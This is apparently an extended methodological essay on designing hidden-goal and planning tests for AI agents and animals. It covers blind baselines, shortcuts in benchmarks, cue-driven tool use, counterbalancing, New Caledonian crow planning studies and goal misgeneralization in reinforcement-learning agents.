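These experiments show that the scene is enough to succeed, but not that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) comes closer to showing this by giving a blank instruction to OpenVLA-OFT, which was trained with instructions. Its success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed, and the only large drop was on LIBERO-Long. This is hard to reconcile with the collapse on LIBERO-Goal in the other two studies, since a blank instruction doesn't tell the robot which of LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks to do.

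A more direct test is to give the robot the wrong instruction for the scene and see whether it follows the instruction or the scene. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports this test on two robot policies. The first carried out the swapped instruction in 97% of trials in a scene where only the instruction had identified the task during training, and in 0% of trials in scenes where the layout had identified it. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene gave 98% and 0%, so it could follow instructions but did so only where training had required it. On the trials where the first policy scored 0%, the second policy, π0.5, followed the swapped instruction 28% of the time and did neither task 42% of the time. How strongly the layout overrides the instruction therefore depends on the policy and its training.

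A simulated two-room test could have the same problem. If a designer builds 50 houses and gives each one a fixed box, an agent can learn which key goes with each house's wallpaper. To prevent this, the designer needs to pair every house with each of the two boxes equally often.

### Blind baselines since 2025

Benchmark designers now often report a blind score, and the results vary considerably. *Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) includes 800 multiple-choice questions about 200 routes through simulated houses. An agent run by a vision-language model had to find a target object, then answer questions about things along a reference route to it, such as whether the robot would see a sink or a houseplant first. The questions had two, three or four options, so chance accuracy averaged 33.0%.

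The agent reached no target in 200 attempts and still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. The same model without any images answered 45.4% correctly. The model answered 57.4% correctly when the software replayed the reference route and gave it the frames that each question relied on. A model that saw only the answer options got 39.0%.

The agent and the blind model did well on different kinds of question, so the near tie between 45.5% and 45.4% does not prove that the agent's images were useless to it. The blind model was better at naming the room an object was in (65.0% against 46.3%), perhaps because its prompt named the target's room and the agent's did not. The agent was better at judging whether an object had gone out of view by the end of the route (61.8% against 36.3%). It is also unfair to blame the agent for all of the failed navigation, because the software ended an attempt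 after eight steps without a change of position. An agent that stood still to look around could therefore be cut off, and 172 of the 200 attempts ended under this rule.

Garg and colleagues also found that one of their controls contained a shortcut. Some questions asked how many rooms the robot had entered, and the number of frames given to the model was set for each question. In 69 of 116 cases, the number of frames equalled the number of rooms. An agent that counted the frames without looking at them would have scored 59.5%, compared with 39.7% for always giving the most common answer. The model that could see the frames scored 68.1% on these questions, but this score doesn't show how much it relied on their content.

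Other recent benchmarks have passed the same check. In *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), which asks about long first-person recordings, a text-only model with 8 billion parameters scored 23.8% on four-option questions, just under chance. In *Lost on Campus* (2026), the larger Qwen3.5-27B scored about the same on spatial questions without images as it would have by guessing or always giving the most common answer, and images improved its score substantially. A blind model that was stronger or had trained on similar questions might find regularities that these missed.

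*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) addresses the first of those concerns by using its strongest model as the blind baseline. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 53.6% on 522 visual reasoning tasks and 6.6% with the pictures and videos removed. The model confidently justified some of its correct blind answers. For example, when asked whether a seated musician could reach the director, it replied that the director was too far away, which happened to be right.

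Repeating the blind test helps separate lucky guesses from answers that can be inferred from the question. The blind model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three. A model that tossed a fair coin on 69 two-way questions and failed everything else would score 6.6%, pass about 60 tasks at least once and pass about 9 every time. The actual results are close to that and, if anything, less consistent. With a strong regularity, the model would have passed the same tasks on every attempt.

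### Training on the test set

A blind score measures the shortcuts a model already has, but it can miss those the model would learn by training on similar material, as agents in simulated worlds usually do. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore propose in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that designers try to exploit their own test before releasing it.

One way to measure how much a model can gain from patterns in a test is to split the test questions into five groups and train a text-only language model on the questions, options and correct answers of four groups. The model then answers the fifth group without images, and the process is repeated with each group held out in turn. The gain is the model's score on the held-out questions minus its score before training.

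On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 24.7% to 42.7% without seeing any video, a gain of 17.9 points before rounding. On CV-Bench, which asks about single images, it gained 13.1 points. Designers built both benchmarks from templates, and some of the answers follow simple patterns. Over half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases and bookcases in none of 42.

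By contrast, training on the test added nothing for MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, but GPT-4o (a 2024 model) answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the picture. Brown and colleagues attributed this mostly to what the model already knew. An agent built on a language model brings the same kind of knowledge to a hidden-goal test. Its training data includes many stories about keys and locked doors, so it may pick up a key because keys usually turn out to matter.

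Regularities in a test also affect what a model learns from training on similar questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it, so the first figure alone is weak evidence that the model became much better at understanding space.

Brown and colleagues then used hand-written filters to remove 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, targeting those with the most predictable answers. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, while its score with video fell less, from 57.1% to 48.7%. The gap between the two widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. This is decent evidence that the filters removed the right questions. But 32.0% is still high for a model that cannot see the video, and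 Brown and colleagues did not rerun their check on the remaining questions, although removing questions can create new patterns.

They warn that a small gain does not prove a test is free of shortcuts, and that a text-only model cannot detect a regularity in the pictures. Their method can also overstate the problem if questions about one room are split between groups, since the model can then use facts about the room from one group to answer questions in another. Keeping each room's questions together reduced the gain on VSI-Bench only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

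The method is easy to apply to the two-room test. For each trial, a designer lists every feature that should not identify the box: the house, the furniture in room B, the positions of the keys, the length of the delay and the trial's place in the sequence. The designer then fits a simple model to predict the correct key from these features, keeping all trials from one house in the same group. This check complements the earlier one on the agent's camera frames, and a designer can run it before any agent exists.

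This check is still necessary when the correct key is drawn at random for each trial. In 20 trials with two equally likely keys, the more common correct key will, by chance, be correct in about 59% of trials on average. Fixing the split at ten and ten avoids this imbalance, but an agent that sees the outcomes could then use the fixed totals to predict the correct key towards the end of the series.

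### Cues that come to trigger a tool

The cases so far concern where something is or what the answer is. Tools can become predictable in a similar way. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally how an agent's choice of tool comes to follow a cue instead of the task. Every prompt in the study states the task, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can choose a tool for a goal that the prompt doesn't state.

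Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could call a web search, which usually helps with the factual questions, or run Python code, which usually helps with the maths. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of which tools it used.

Each training run used one cue, which appeared in every question of one type and in none of the other. Three cues suggested searching: a line that looked like a web-index number, a tag reading "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others, including a Python notebook cell header, suggested code. None of the cues contained information about whether the question needed a tool.

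To measure the effect, they gave the trained agent each test problem twice, once with the cue and once without:

ΔTool = (rate of tool calls with the cue) − (rate of tool calls without it).

Both versions use the same problem, so its difficulty and subject don't affect the difference between them. A positive value on problems where the tool doesn't help means that the cue is driving the choice. The next table gives search rates on maths problems for agents that had seen the cue only on factual questions. The maths problems in training came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems not used in training.

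| Cue | DeepMath, with / without cue | ΔSearch | GSM8K, with / without cue | ΔSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | 22.6% / 2.7% | +19.9 | 40.1% / 0.9% | +39.2 |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | +21.7 | 9.5% / 0.0% | +9.5 |
| Reference tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | +7.7 | 21.3% / 1.2% | +20.1 |

An agent searched the web on 40.1% of school maths problems when it saw the web-index line, and on 0.9% of the same problems when it did not. The wording of the cues alone cannot explain this, because adding the cues at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points in agents that had trained on the same questions without any cue, and by at most 0.4 points in the untrained model.

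Scoring only the final answers would not have revealed the effect, because the agent got 83.0% of the GSM8K problems right with the web-index line and 84.4% without it. When the line was present, the agent evidently ran the search, ignored the results and solved the problem anyway, so the reward during training could not correct the habit either.

The code cues had no such effect. In an agent trained with these cues on its maths problems, they raised Python calls on factual questions by at most 1.4 points more than in an agent trained without them. Yang and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that an agent can come to associate a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. Over 30 training steps, the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

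The code cues might also have failed because they suggest Python less strongly than a web-index line suggests searching. To separate the two explanations, Yang and colleagues swapped the cues. Code cues on factual questions, which the agent did learn, raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. Search cues on maths problems, which it did not learn, raised Python calls on factual questions by at most 2.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that competence makes the shortcut possible and that a cue with a fitting meaning makes it much stronger.

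The evidence is better for the second part than for the first. The swap changed the meaning of the cue and kept the task the same, and the effect shrank from as much as 39.2 points to 3.5. The claim about competence rests on one task that the agent learned and one that it didn't, and those tasks also used different tools. Training until the maths improved would have been a stronger test. Each condition also had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

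They then varied how reliably the cue went with the search questions, using the answer-tag instruction.

| Share of cued training examples that were search questions | ΔSearch, DeepMath | ΔSearch, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | +0.0 | +0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | +0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect largely vanished below 80%, which suggests that a mild imbalance may do little harm. But this result comes from one cue, one model and a short training run, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold holds elsewhere. An agent that trains for millions of steps has far more opportunity to pick up a weak regularity. Counterbalancing corresponds to the bottom row and does not depend on where the threshold lies.

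Finally, they removed the shortcut by changing the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 for each one that was not:

total reward = reward for the answer − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls.

With this penalty, no cue raised the search rate on maths problems by more than 0.3 points. Accuracy did not fall, and on GSM8K with the web-index line it rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. But the judge was instructed to count any web search on a maths problem as unnecessary, so the reward penalised the same behaviour that the test measured. The published results for this reward also cover only maths problems, so they do not show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

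A tester could also apply the paired measure to a truly hidden goal. Suppose that in training a blue rug usually lay in room B when room A held the triangular box. The tester puts the square box in room A and runs each trial twice, once with the rug and once without, then compares how often the agent takes the triangular key. If it does so in 45% of trials with the rug and 10% without, the rug raises the rate by 35 percentage points. The agent can't check its choice against the box while it stands in room B, so it might rely on the rug more than Yang and colleagues' agent relied on a tag beside a problem it could read. A difference near zero would indicate that the rug had little effect, but the tester would have to repeat the comparison for other cues, such as the curtains.

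## Swapping which tool is correct

In the ape and raven studies, the same object was correct throughout a series of trials, so an animal that had come to like that object could score 100%. Counterbalancing removes this advantage. In the two-room test, room A holds the triangular box on half the trials and the square box on the other half, while room B always holds both keys. An agent that always takes the triangular key is right only when the box is triangular, so it scores exactly 50%.

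A weaker preference does no better on average. Suppose the agent takes the triangular key with probability q, whatever it saw in room A. It is right with probability q when the box is triangular and 1 − q when it is square, so its expected score is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½.

Since q cancels out, the tester does not need to know which key the agent prefers, or how strongly, or why.

Extra objects do not lower this figure. If room B also holds a round key and a spoon, a random guesser scores 25%, but an agent that always takes the triangular key still scores 50%. In a test with two equally common goals and many distractors, the baseline is therefore 50% rather than 1/n, where n is the number of objects.

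### Scores for each box

A total score can hide a preference, so testers should report the results for each box separately. Let h be the rate at which the agent takes the triangular key when the box is triangular, and f the rate at which it takes that key when the box is square. If it always takes one of the two keys, then

score = ½h + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(h − f).

The difference h − f measures how much the choice depends on the box. An agent with h = 75% and f = 25% and an agent with h = 100% and f = 50% both score 75%, and their choices depend on the box equally. But the second agent also strongly favours the triangular key, and it performs at chance on square boxes.

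Scoring each box separately also reveals a preference for one tool when one box is more common. In the earlier example, the agent that always took the triangular key scored 80% overall, but it got 100% on one box and 0% on the other, which averages 50%.

Group averages can also hide preferences. If half the agents always take the triangular key and half always take the square one, the group scores 50% on each box and appears to be guessing. Scores for each agent on each box would show that none of them guessed.

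### Positions, colours and order

The same method works for other features. The correct key should be on the left in half the trials and red in half the trials. But balancing each feature separately is not enough, as these four trials show.

| Triangular key | Square key | Correct key |
|---|---|---|
| Red, left | Blue, right | Triangular |
| Blue, right | Red, left | Triangular |
| Blue, left | Red, right | Square |
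| Red, right | Blue, left | Square |

The correct key is triangular twice, red twice and on the left twice. Any rule based on one feature scores 50%, but an agent that memorises the four layouts scores 100% without ever seeing the box. To prevent this, the tester has to use every layout equally often with each box, so that the layout contains no information about the answer. This takes eight trials instead of four.

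The order of trials can be a cue too. If the two boxes strictly alternate, an agent that starts with the correct key and then switches keys every time gets every trial right. A random order prevents this.

### Three tools and nine crows

The best-known planning study to swap the correct tool is the crow experiment by Boeckle and colleagues. The team included researchers who had disagreed about whether animals plan, and they registered the design in advance. They trained nine New Caledonian crows to use three tools, each with its own apparatus. The crows used a stick to get meat out of a horizontal tube, dropped a stone onto a collapsible platform to release food, and posted a hook through a slot to get food from a dispenser. An experimenter triggered the dispenser by remote control, so the tool did not function as a hook. Three crows did not learn which tool went with which apparatus and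 took no further part.

The other six then learned the time sequence. For one minute, a crow looked at an apparatus with food in it. It then moved to the next compartment, where it could not see the apparatus. After five minutes it chose one of five objects: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a piece of food. Ten minutes later, the door opened and the crow could return to the apparatus with the object it had chosen. The crows liked meat much more than apple, and the researchers used this to vary the correct choice.

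| Condition | Apparatus | Food inside | Food on the tray | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, training | Tube | Meat | Apple | Stick |
| 2, training | Tube | Apple | Meat | Meat |
| 3, test | Platform | Meat | Apple | Stone |
| 4, test | Dispenser | Meat | Apple | Hook |

Conditions 1 and 2 alternated until a crow had made seven correct choices out of ten in each. Four of the six crows did so, in 20 to 25 trials. Boeckle and colleagues wanted this training to teach the birds to pay attention to the apparatus, because it would be available again later. But a crow could pass without remembering what was in the tube, by taking the meat whenever the tray held meat and the stick otherwise. The four crows took the meat on every trial of Condition 2, and all their mistakes were in Condition 1.

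The training made the later test harder to pass by habit. The stick was the only tool that had earned food in this sequence, so a crow relying on past reward should have kept choosing it, but the stick was always the wrong choice in the test.

Each of the four crows had five trials with the platform and five with the dispenser. Boeckle and colleagues published every choice, so we can score the two tasks separately.

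| Crow | Platform, stone correct | Dispenser, hook correct | Total | Stones taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 9 of 10 | 6 |
| Triton | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 6 |
| Uranus | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 8 |
| Saturn | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 10 | 0 |

Neptune, Triton and Uranus never took the stick in their 30 test trials, which is good evidence that they were not just taking the tool that had most recently brought a reward. The four birds also chose correctly in six of their eight first trials (one per bird with each apparatus), before they could have learned from a reward for using that tool in this sequence.

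Saturn took the stick twice and the hook five times, then took nothing in the last three trials. General clumsiness with tools is unlikely to explain this, because *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* reports that Saturn had solved an earlier tool problem in 20 of 20 trials.

### Checking the statistics

Boeckle and colleagues compared each score with a 20% chance of picking the right object out of five. They give p = 0.026 for five correct choices out of ten and p = 0.005 for six, but these are the probabilities of getting *exactly* five or six right. A significance test should use the probability of a score at least that high, which is about 0.033 for five and 0.006 for six. Both scores remain significant at the thresholds the researchers used (5% and 1%).

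The choice of 20% as the chance level matters more. None of the crows took the apple or the ball during the study, so they may have learned to ignore both. Boeckle and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis as if there had been three options, and the same three crows still beat chance. A crow guessing among three tools would get seven or more out of ten correct with a probability of about 0.02. It would get five or more correct 21% of the time, so a score of five would no longer be significant.

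Both analyses test whether the crows were guessing evenly, so neither accounts for fixed preferences. A crow that took the stone on every trial would always score five out of ten, the score the researchers needed for significance at the 5% level. A crow that took whichever tool had last earned it food could also score five. It would take the stone and get the meat, then take the stone again with the dispenser and get nothing, then go back to the stone.

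Uranus took the stone in eight trials out of ten, so this is a real concern. Both of the hooks she took were for the dispenser, though, so her choices still depended somewhat on the apparatus. One way to judge such a pattern is to keep a crow's ten choices fixed and shuffle which apparatus went with each. A crow that took eight stones, as Uranus did, would then get seven or more right 22% of the time. The figure is 26% for Triton and 2.4% for Neptune, who got nine right, so only Neptune's result is convincing on its own.

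The group result is stronger evidence that the birds' choices depended on what they had seen. The four crows made 26 correct choices out of 40, and shuffling all their choices in this way gives 26 or more only about 0.2% of the time. The evidence that this was true of three individual crows is weaker than it appears from the published p-values.

The order of the trials weakens Neptune's result. Conditions 3 and 4 strictly alternated, and Neptune's first nine choices alternated between stone and hook, starting with the stone. She may have remembered the apparatus each time, or she may have just switched tools each time. The crows had also just spent at least 20 training trials in which the correct choice alternated between a stick and a piece of meat. Neptune's tenth choice, another stone, was incorrect and also broke the alternation. Triton and Uranus did not alternate, and the combined score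 of the three crows other than Neptune would still come up by shuffling only about 4% of the time. A random trial order would have shown whether Neptune was remembering the apparatus or just alternating.

### Children with a pencil and a paperclip

Miller and colleagues designed their test with three- to five-year-olds so that researchers could use a similar one with crows. Children first had at least three practice trials with each of the three devices, so they had similar experience of earning a sticker with the pencil (for the tube) and the paperclip (for the feeder). They then practised the sequence of looking, waiting, choosing and returning with the third device, which needed a stone.

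Each child had one trial with the tube and one with the feeder, and the order varied between children. Miller and colleagues also varied whether the two-minute or the five-minute delay came first, which made no detectable difference. During the delays the children did other tasks, such as repeating digits, which would have made it harder to keep rehearsing the answer.

A child who always took the pencil would get exactly one trial right. A guesser would get both right 25% of the time, one right 50% of the time and neither right 25% of the time. The number of children with two correct choices is therefore more informative than the average. Miller and colleagues report averages and standard deviations, from which we can work out how many children got each score. (For the five-year-olds, the published figures do not fit any whole numbers exactly, so the table gives the closest match.)

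| Age | Average score | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1.10 | 8 of 30 (27%) | 17 | 5 |
| Four | 1.50 | 14 of 28 (50%) | 14 | 0 |
| Five | 1.48 | 19 of 29 (66%) | 5 | 5 |

The three-year-olds' scores look much like guessing. The four- and five-year-olds have almost identical averages but different distributions of scores. No four-year-old got both trials wrong, which would be very unlikely if many of them had guessed on both. Perhaps half of the four-year-olds knew the answer and half took the same tool twice. Or perhaps all of them knew one pairing, such as pencil and tube, and guessed on the other device, which would also give about 14 children with two right, 14 with one and none with zero.

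Scores for each device would distinguish these explanations. Under the first, the children would do equally well on both devices if equal numbers favoured the pencil and the paperclip. Under the second, they would score 100% on one device and 50% on the other. Miller and colleagues included the device in their statistical model and report only an effect of age, which makes a gap that large unlikely. But they analysed all ages together, and their article does not give a score for each device.

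The four-year-olds succeeded, whereas children of that age in the vending-machine study chose at chance between two tokens that had both earned rewards. Miller and colleagues suggest that their short delays may have made the test easier. The objects may have helped too, since a pencil is an obvious thing to push through a tube, while the tokens were just shapes.

### Rules that link an apparatus to a tool

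Swapping which tool is correct prevents an agent from succeeding through a fixed preference for one tool, but the agent can still succeed through a conditional association. This table shows what an agent with perfect memory would score in the crow test with each strategy.

| Strategy | Platform | Dispenser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess among five objects | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Guess among three tools | 33% | 33% | 33% |
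| Always take the stick | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always take the stone | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Start with the stone, then alternate with the hook | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the rules "platform, stone" and "dispenser, hook" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The crows could have learned those two rules before the test, when they practised choosing the stone for the platform and the hook for the dispenser. The researchers dropped the birds that failed to learn these pairings. The test added a five-minute gap between seeing the apparatus and choosing a tool, and a ten-minute wait after the choice. A crow could get through the first gap by remembering the platform. Or it might think of the stone as soon as it saw the platform, and then look for a stone on the tray without having to remember the platform.

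The learning model that Lind applied to the ape and raven studies can be extended to cover this by assuming that the animal learns a separate value for each combination of remembered apparatus and object, instead of one value for each object. If the paired tool has a value of 0.9, the other four objects have values of 0.1 each, and β is 5, the model predicts that the animal will choose the correct tool about 93% of the time with either apparatus, still without representing any future event.

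This model can also reproduce the uneven scores. If the animal remembers the apparatus on 60% of trials and takes the stone whenever it has forgotten, it is right about 96% of the time with the platform and 56% of the time with the dispenser, or 76% overall. The corresponding figures for Neptune, Triton and Uranus were 93%, 60% and 77%. But a crow that planned when it remembered the apparatus and took the stone otherwise would produce the same pattern, so the match does not favour either explanation.

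Boeckle and colleagues accept that they "cannot completely rule out" associative learning, but give three reasons for thinking it unlikely. First, the crows learned the time sequence with the tube and took the test with other apparatuses. This excludes a rule learned for the whole sequence, such as "platform, wait, stone, wait, meat", but the crows had already learned to pair the stone with the platform and could have used that pairing in the test. Second, they point to the two delays. The first delay shows that the crows used memory, but a conditional association also requires memory. The second delay would make it harder to learn a new pairing from the reward, but the crows had already learned these pairings.

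Their third reason is that each tool was correct on one trial and a distractor on the next, so a crow could not succeed by taking whichever tool had most recently earned food. This is right, and ruling out that strategy is the main benefit of the swap. But the swap only rules out strategies that ignore the apparatus. A crow that had learned to associate each apparatus with a particular tool would switch tools when the apparatus changed, just as a crow that planned would.

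Other researchers remain divided. De Mahy, Esteve and Santariello commented on the study in "New test, old problems" (2021), and Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour* (2021). A 2024 review, *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, calls the field "highly controversial" but regards the evidence from crows and their relatives as the strongest so far. According to the review, the crow study controlled for simple associative explanations and the ape studies did not. This comparison is fair if "simple" means a preference for one rewarded tool.

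Boeckle and colleagues propose a further control, in which the crow watches someone remove or destroy the apparatus after the first stage. A crow that follows the rule "platform, stone" might still take the stone, while one that plans should take the apple. This control works only if the crow wants the apple, and these birds never took it. The researchers suggest using one low-value food in training and another in the test, or adding trials in which the distractor is the best choice.

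### The swap with software agents

For each simulated house, a program can generate the eight versions of the trial that counterbalancing requires, one for each combination of box, key positions and key colours. Unlike a crow, the agent can also start each trial with its memory cleared, which prevents it from alternating between keys.

Trials are also easy to run, which helps when the effect is modest. Triton took the stone on 80% of platform trials and 40% of dispenser trials. With five trials of each, that 40-percentage-point difference could easily be luck. With 50 of each, the same difference would have a standard error of about 9 points, leaving little doubt that the choice depended on the apparatus.

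Language models that call tools can also prefer some tools over others. *BiasBusters* (2025) studies this bias and ways to reduce it. In a text version of the two-room test, the tester would swap the order in which the description lists the keys, and swap their names so that "key A" is triangular in half the trials. Trials with different boxes should be interleaved. One set of results in *BiasBusters* varied unusually widely because the company running the model had updated it without notice between runs. If a tester ran all the triangular-box trials before such an update and all the square-box trials after it, a change in the model could look like an effect of the box.

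Training needs the same balance as the test. If the triangular box appears in 80% of training episodes, an agent that always chooses the tool for that box succeeds 80% of the time, so remembering which box it saw in room A can add at most 20 percentage points. With equal numbers of each box, remembering can add up to 50 points. An agent trained on the unbalanced version may fail a balanced test simply because remembering the box helped so little in training.

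Equal numbers of episodes do not guarantee equal rewards. Suppose the square key is harder to turn, so the agent opens triangular boxes in 90% of their episodes and square boxes in 60%. The agent then gets 1.5 times as many rewards from using the triangular key as from using the square key. Showing the square box in 60% of episodes would equalise the rewards but would also make the square key the right answer more often. It is better to remove the difference in difficulty by giving the agent extra practice at turning the square key before the two-room training begins.

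The drawback of balanced training is that it teaches the agent exactly which key goes with which box. An agent that has opened thousands of both kinds of box can pass every swap by conditional association. The crow study suggests a partial solution. The tester trains the agent to use the triangular and square keys with the boxes in view, but teaches it the two-room sequence using only a third, round box. The first triangular and square boxes the agent meets in the two-room sequence are then test trials. Success would show that the agent can apply a known pairing after a delay it has never experienced with that box, although it could still be looking up the pairing.

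The tester can also randomize which key opens which box in each episode and have the agent find out by trying the keys in an earlier room. A table of pairings learned in training is then useless, but the agent could learn to build a new table in each episode and look up the right key later.

A chain of two steps is harder to solve by lookup. Suppose the agent learns in one room that the square key opens a cupboard, and in another that the cupboard contains a crowbar. Room A then holds a box with no keyhole, and the agent knows that a crowbar can force it open. In room B, the agent chooses between the square key and a triangular one. It has never used the square key to get into such a box or seen anyone do so, and neither key resembles anything on the box. To have a reason for taking the square key, it must work out that the key opens the cupboard, the cupboard contains the crowbar and the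 crowbar will get it the reward. The tester should swap the keys' roles here as well, so that on half the trials the triangular key opens the cupboard with the crowbar and the square key opens an empty one.

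## Changing or removing the goal

A tester has to change something the agent's learned rule does not cover to catch an agent that passes every swap by conditional association. The table lists six changes to the two-room test, from weakest to strongest. The fixed preference here is for the triangular key, and the conditional association links each hole to the key of the same shape.

| Change | Fixed preference | Conditional association | Planning |
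|---|---|---|---|
| New layout: different rooms and furniture | Right half the time | Right | Right |
| New position: the box is in another corner of room A | Right half the time; an agent that prefers a place returns to the old corner | Right | Right |
| New object: a box with a star-shaped hole, and a star-shaped key beside the triangular one | Triangular key, wrong | Star key if the rule is "match the shape", otherwise a guess | Star key |
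| New pairing: something blocks the triangular hole, and a crowbar the agent has used on crates lies beside the triangular key | Triangular key, wrong | Triangular key, wrong | Crowbar |
| New causal relation: the agent has just seen the square key open a triangular lock and the triangular key jam in it | Triangular key, wrong | Triangular key, wrong | Square key |
| No goal: the agent sees someone empty the triangular box, and a small coin lies beside the keys | Triangular key, wrong | Triangular key, wrong | Coin |

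### New layouts and new positions

Moving the goal reveals more about an agent than changing the layout, which detects little besides a memorised series of moves. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. A program generated varied levels, so the agent could not rely on memorised moves. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

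The agent could see the coin as it passed, so this was not a hidden-goal test, but it does show how an otherwise capable agent behaves when it has a fixed preference for a place. To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

A success rate can hide this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent on 100,000 *CoinRun* levels and tested it on 50,000 with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that only moved right, with some jumps, got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent may have done 3.63 points better only because it was better at staying alive. A fairer baseline is an agent with the same skills that can't see the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated this by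 counting how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the visible coin slightly less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

Armstrong and colleagues' method, ACE, raised the success rate to 71.70% without any reward from the new levels. The agent explored 50 of them and formed two hypotheses about what the reward was for, and a person chose between them. It then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with the coin moved. The result shows that an agent can learn the right goal from very little feedback, but not that the original agent generalised, because the agent had already trained with moved coins before the final test.

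Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere. Mazes required more variation. An agent that had always found cheese in or near the top right corner kept heading there until Langosco and colleagues had scattered the cheese over quite a large area. Testers therefore need to know exactly which positions occurred in training, since a few stray examples can make a held-out position familiar to the agent.

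### Objects the agent has never seen

When a test replaces the goal with a new object, there may be no right answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. But in training, either colour or shape could have defined the goal, so neither choice would be evidence of planning.

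Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, or first one and then another. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included one colour and two shapes that no agent had met in training. Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the result with the gem. Agents trained on a second goal also remained attracted to features of the first.

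The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. They call such preferences coherent, but this coherence is not evidence of planning. Their formula is the softmax rule in Lind's model with two options and β = 1. An agent that stores one number per object and predicts nothing would fit it perfectly, while an agent that planned in the two-room test would fit it badly, because its ranking of the keys would change with the box.

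Earlier goals that persist are a practical problem for testers. An agent that once learned to collect crosses might take a star-shaped key because it looks a bit like a cross. Testers could detect this by offering the same key on trials with a box that the key does not open.

### Crows with two tools in succession

Combining familiar things in new ways avoids some of these problems, since the agent already knows what each part does. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave 14 crows problems that required using one tool to get another.

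A wooden screen divided the set-up into three large compartments and a small one, and a crow could see into only one large compartment at a time. The crow had a minute to look round before an experimenter put a tool in the small compartment. It then had to decide where to take the tool. In the stick version, the tool was a short stick, and the food was on a collapsible platform that only a stone could release. One tube held a stone and another held a useless stick. The crow had to pull out the stone with the short stick and then drop the stone onto the platform. In the stone version, the crow had to use a stone to release a long stick, then use that stick to get food from a tube.

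A crow passed if it got 16 out of 20 trials right. Within 40 trials, ten of the 14 crows passed the stick version, but only two passed the stone version. Some crows passed at trials 22 and 23, so any 20 consecutive trials evidently counted. Under that rule, a crow that guessed between the two tools would pass within 40 trials about 3.5% of the time. Luck cannot explain ten of 14 crows passing, but two or more would pass by luck about 8% of the time.

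The stick version also had an easy solution. The stone was always the useful second tool, so a crow could pass the test by going to wherever it had seen the stone. It would have to remember the stone's location, which varied, but could forget the food.

Gruber and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, which mixed both versions with "shortcut" trials. In these, the crow started with a stone, the food was on a platform, and the other two compartments held sticks it did not need. It had to take the stone straight to the food. Four of the eight crows passed: Neptune after 25 trials, Mars after 26, Triton after 39 and Mercury after 69. Saturn, who had made no mistakes in the stick version, failed.

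A third of the trials were shortcuts, so a crow that got all of them wrong could score at most 13 or 14 out of 20. The pass mark allowed four mistakes, so the four crows that passed must have solved some shortcuts, but they may have solved only two or three of the six or seven.

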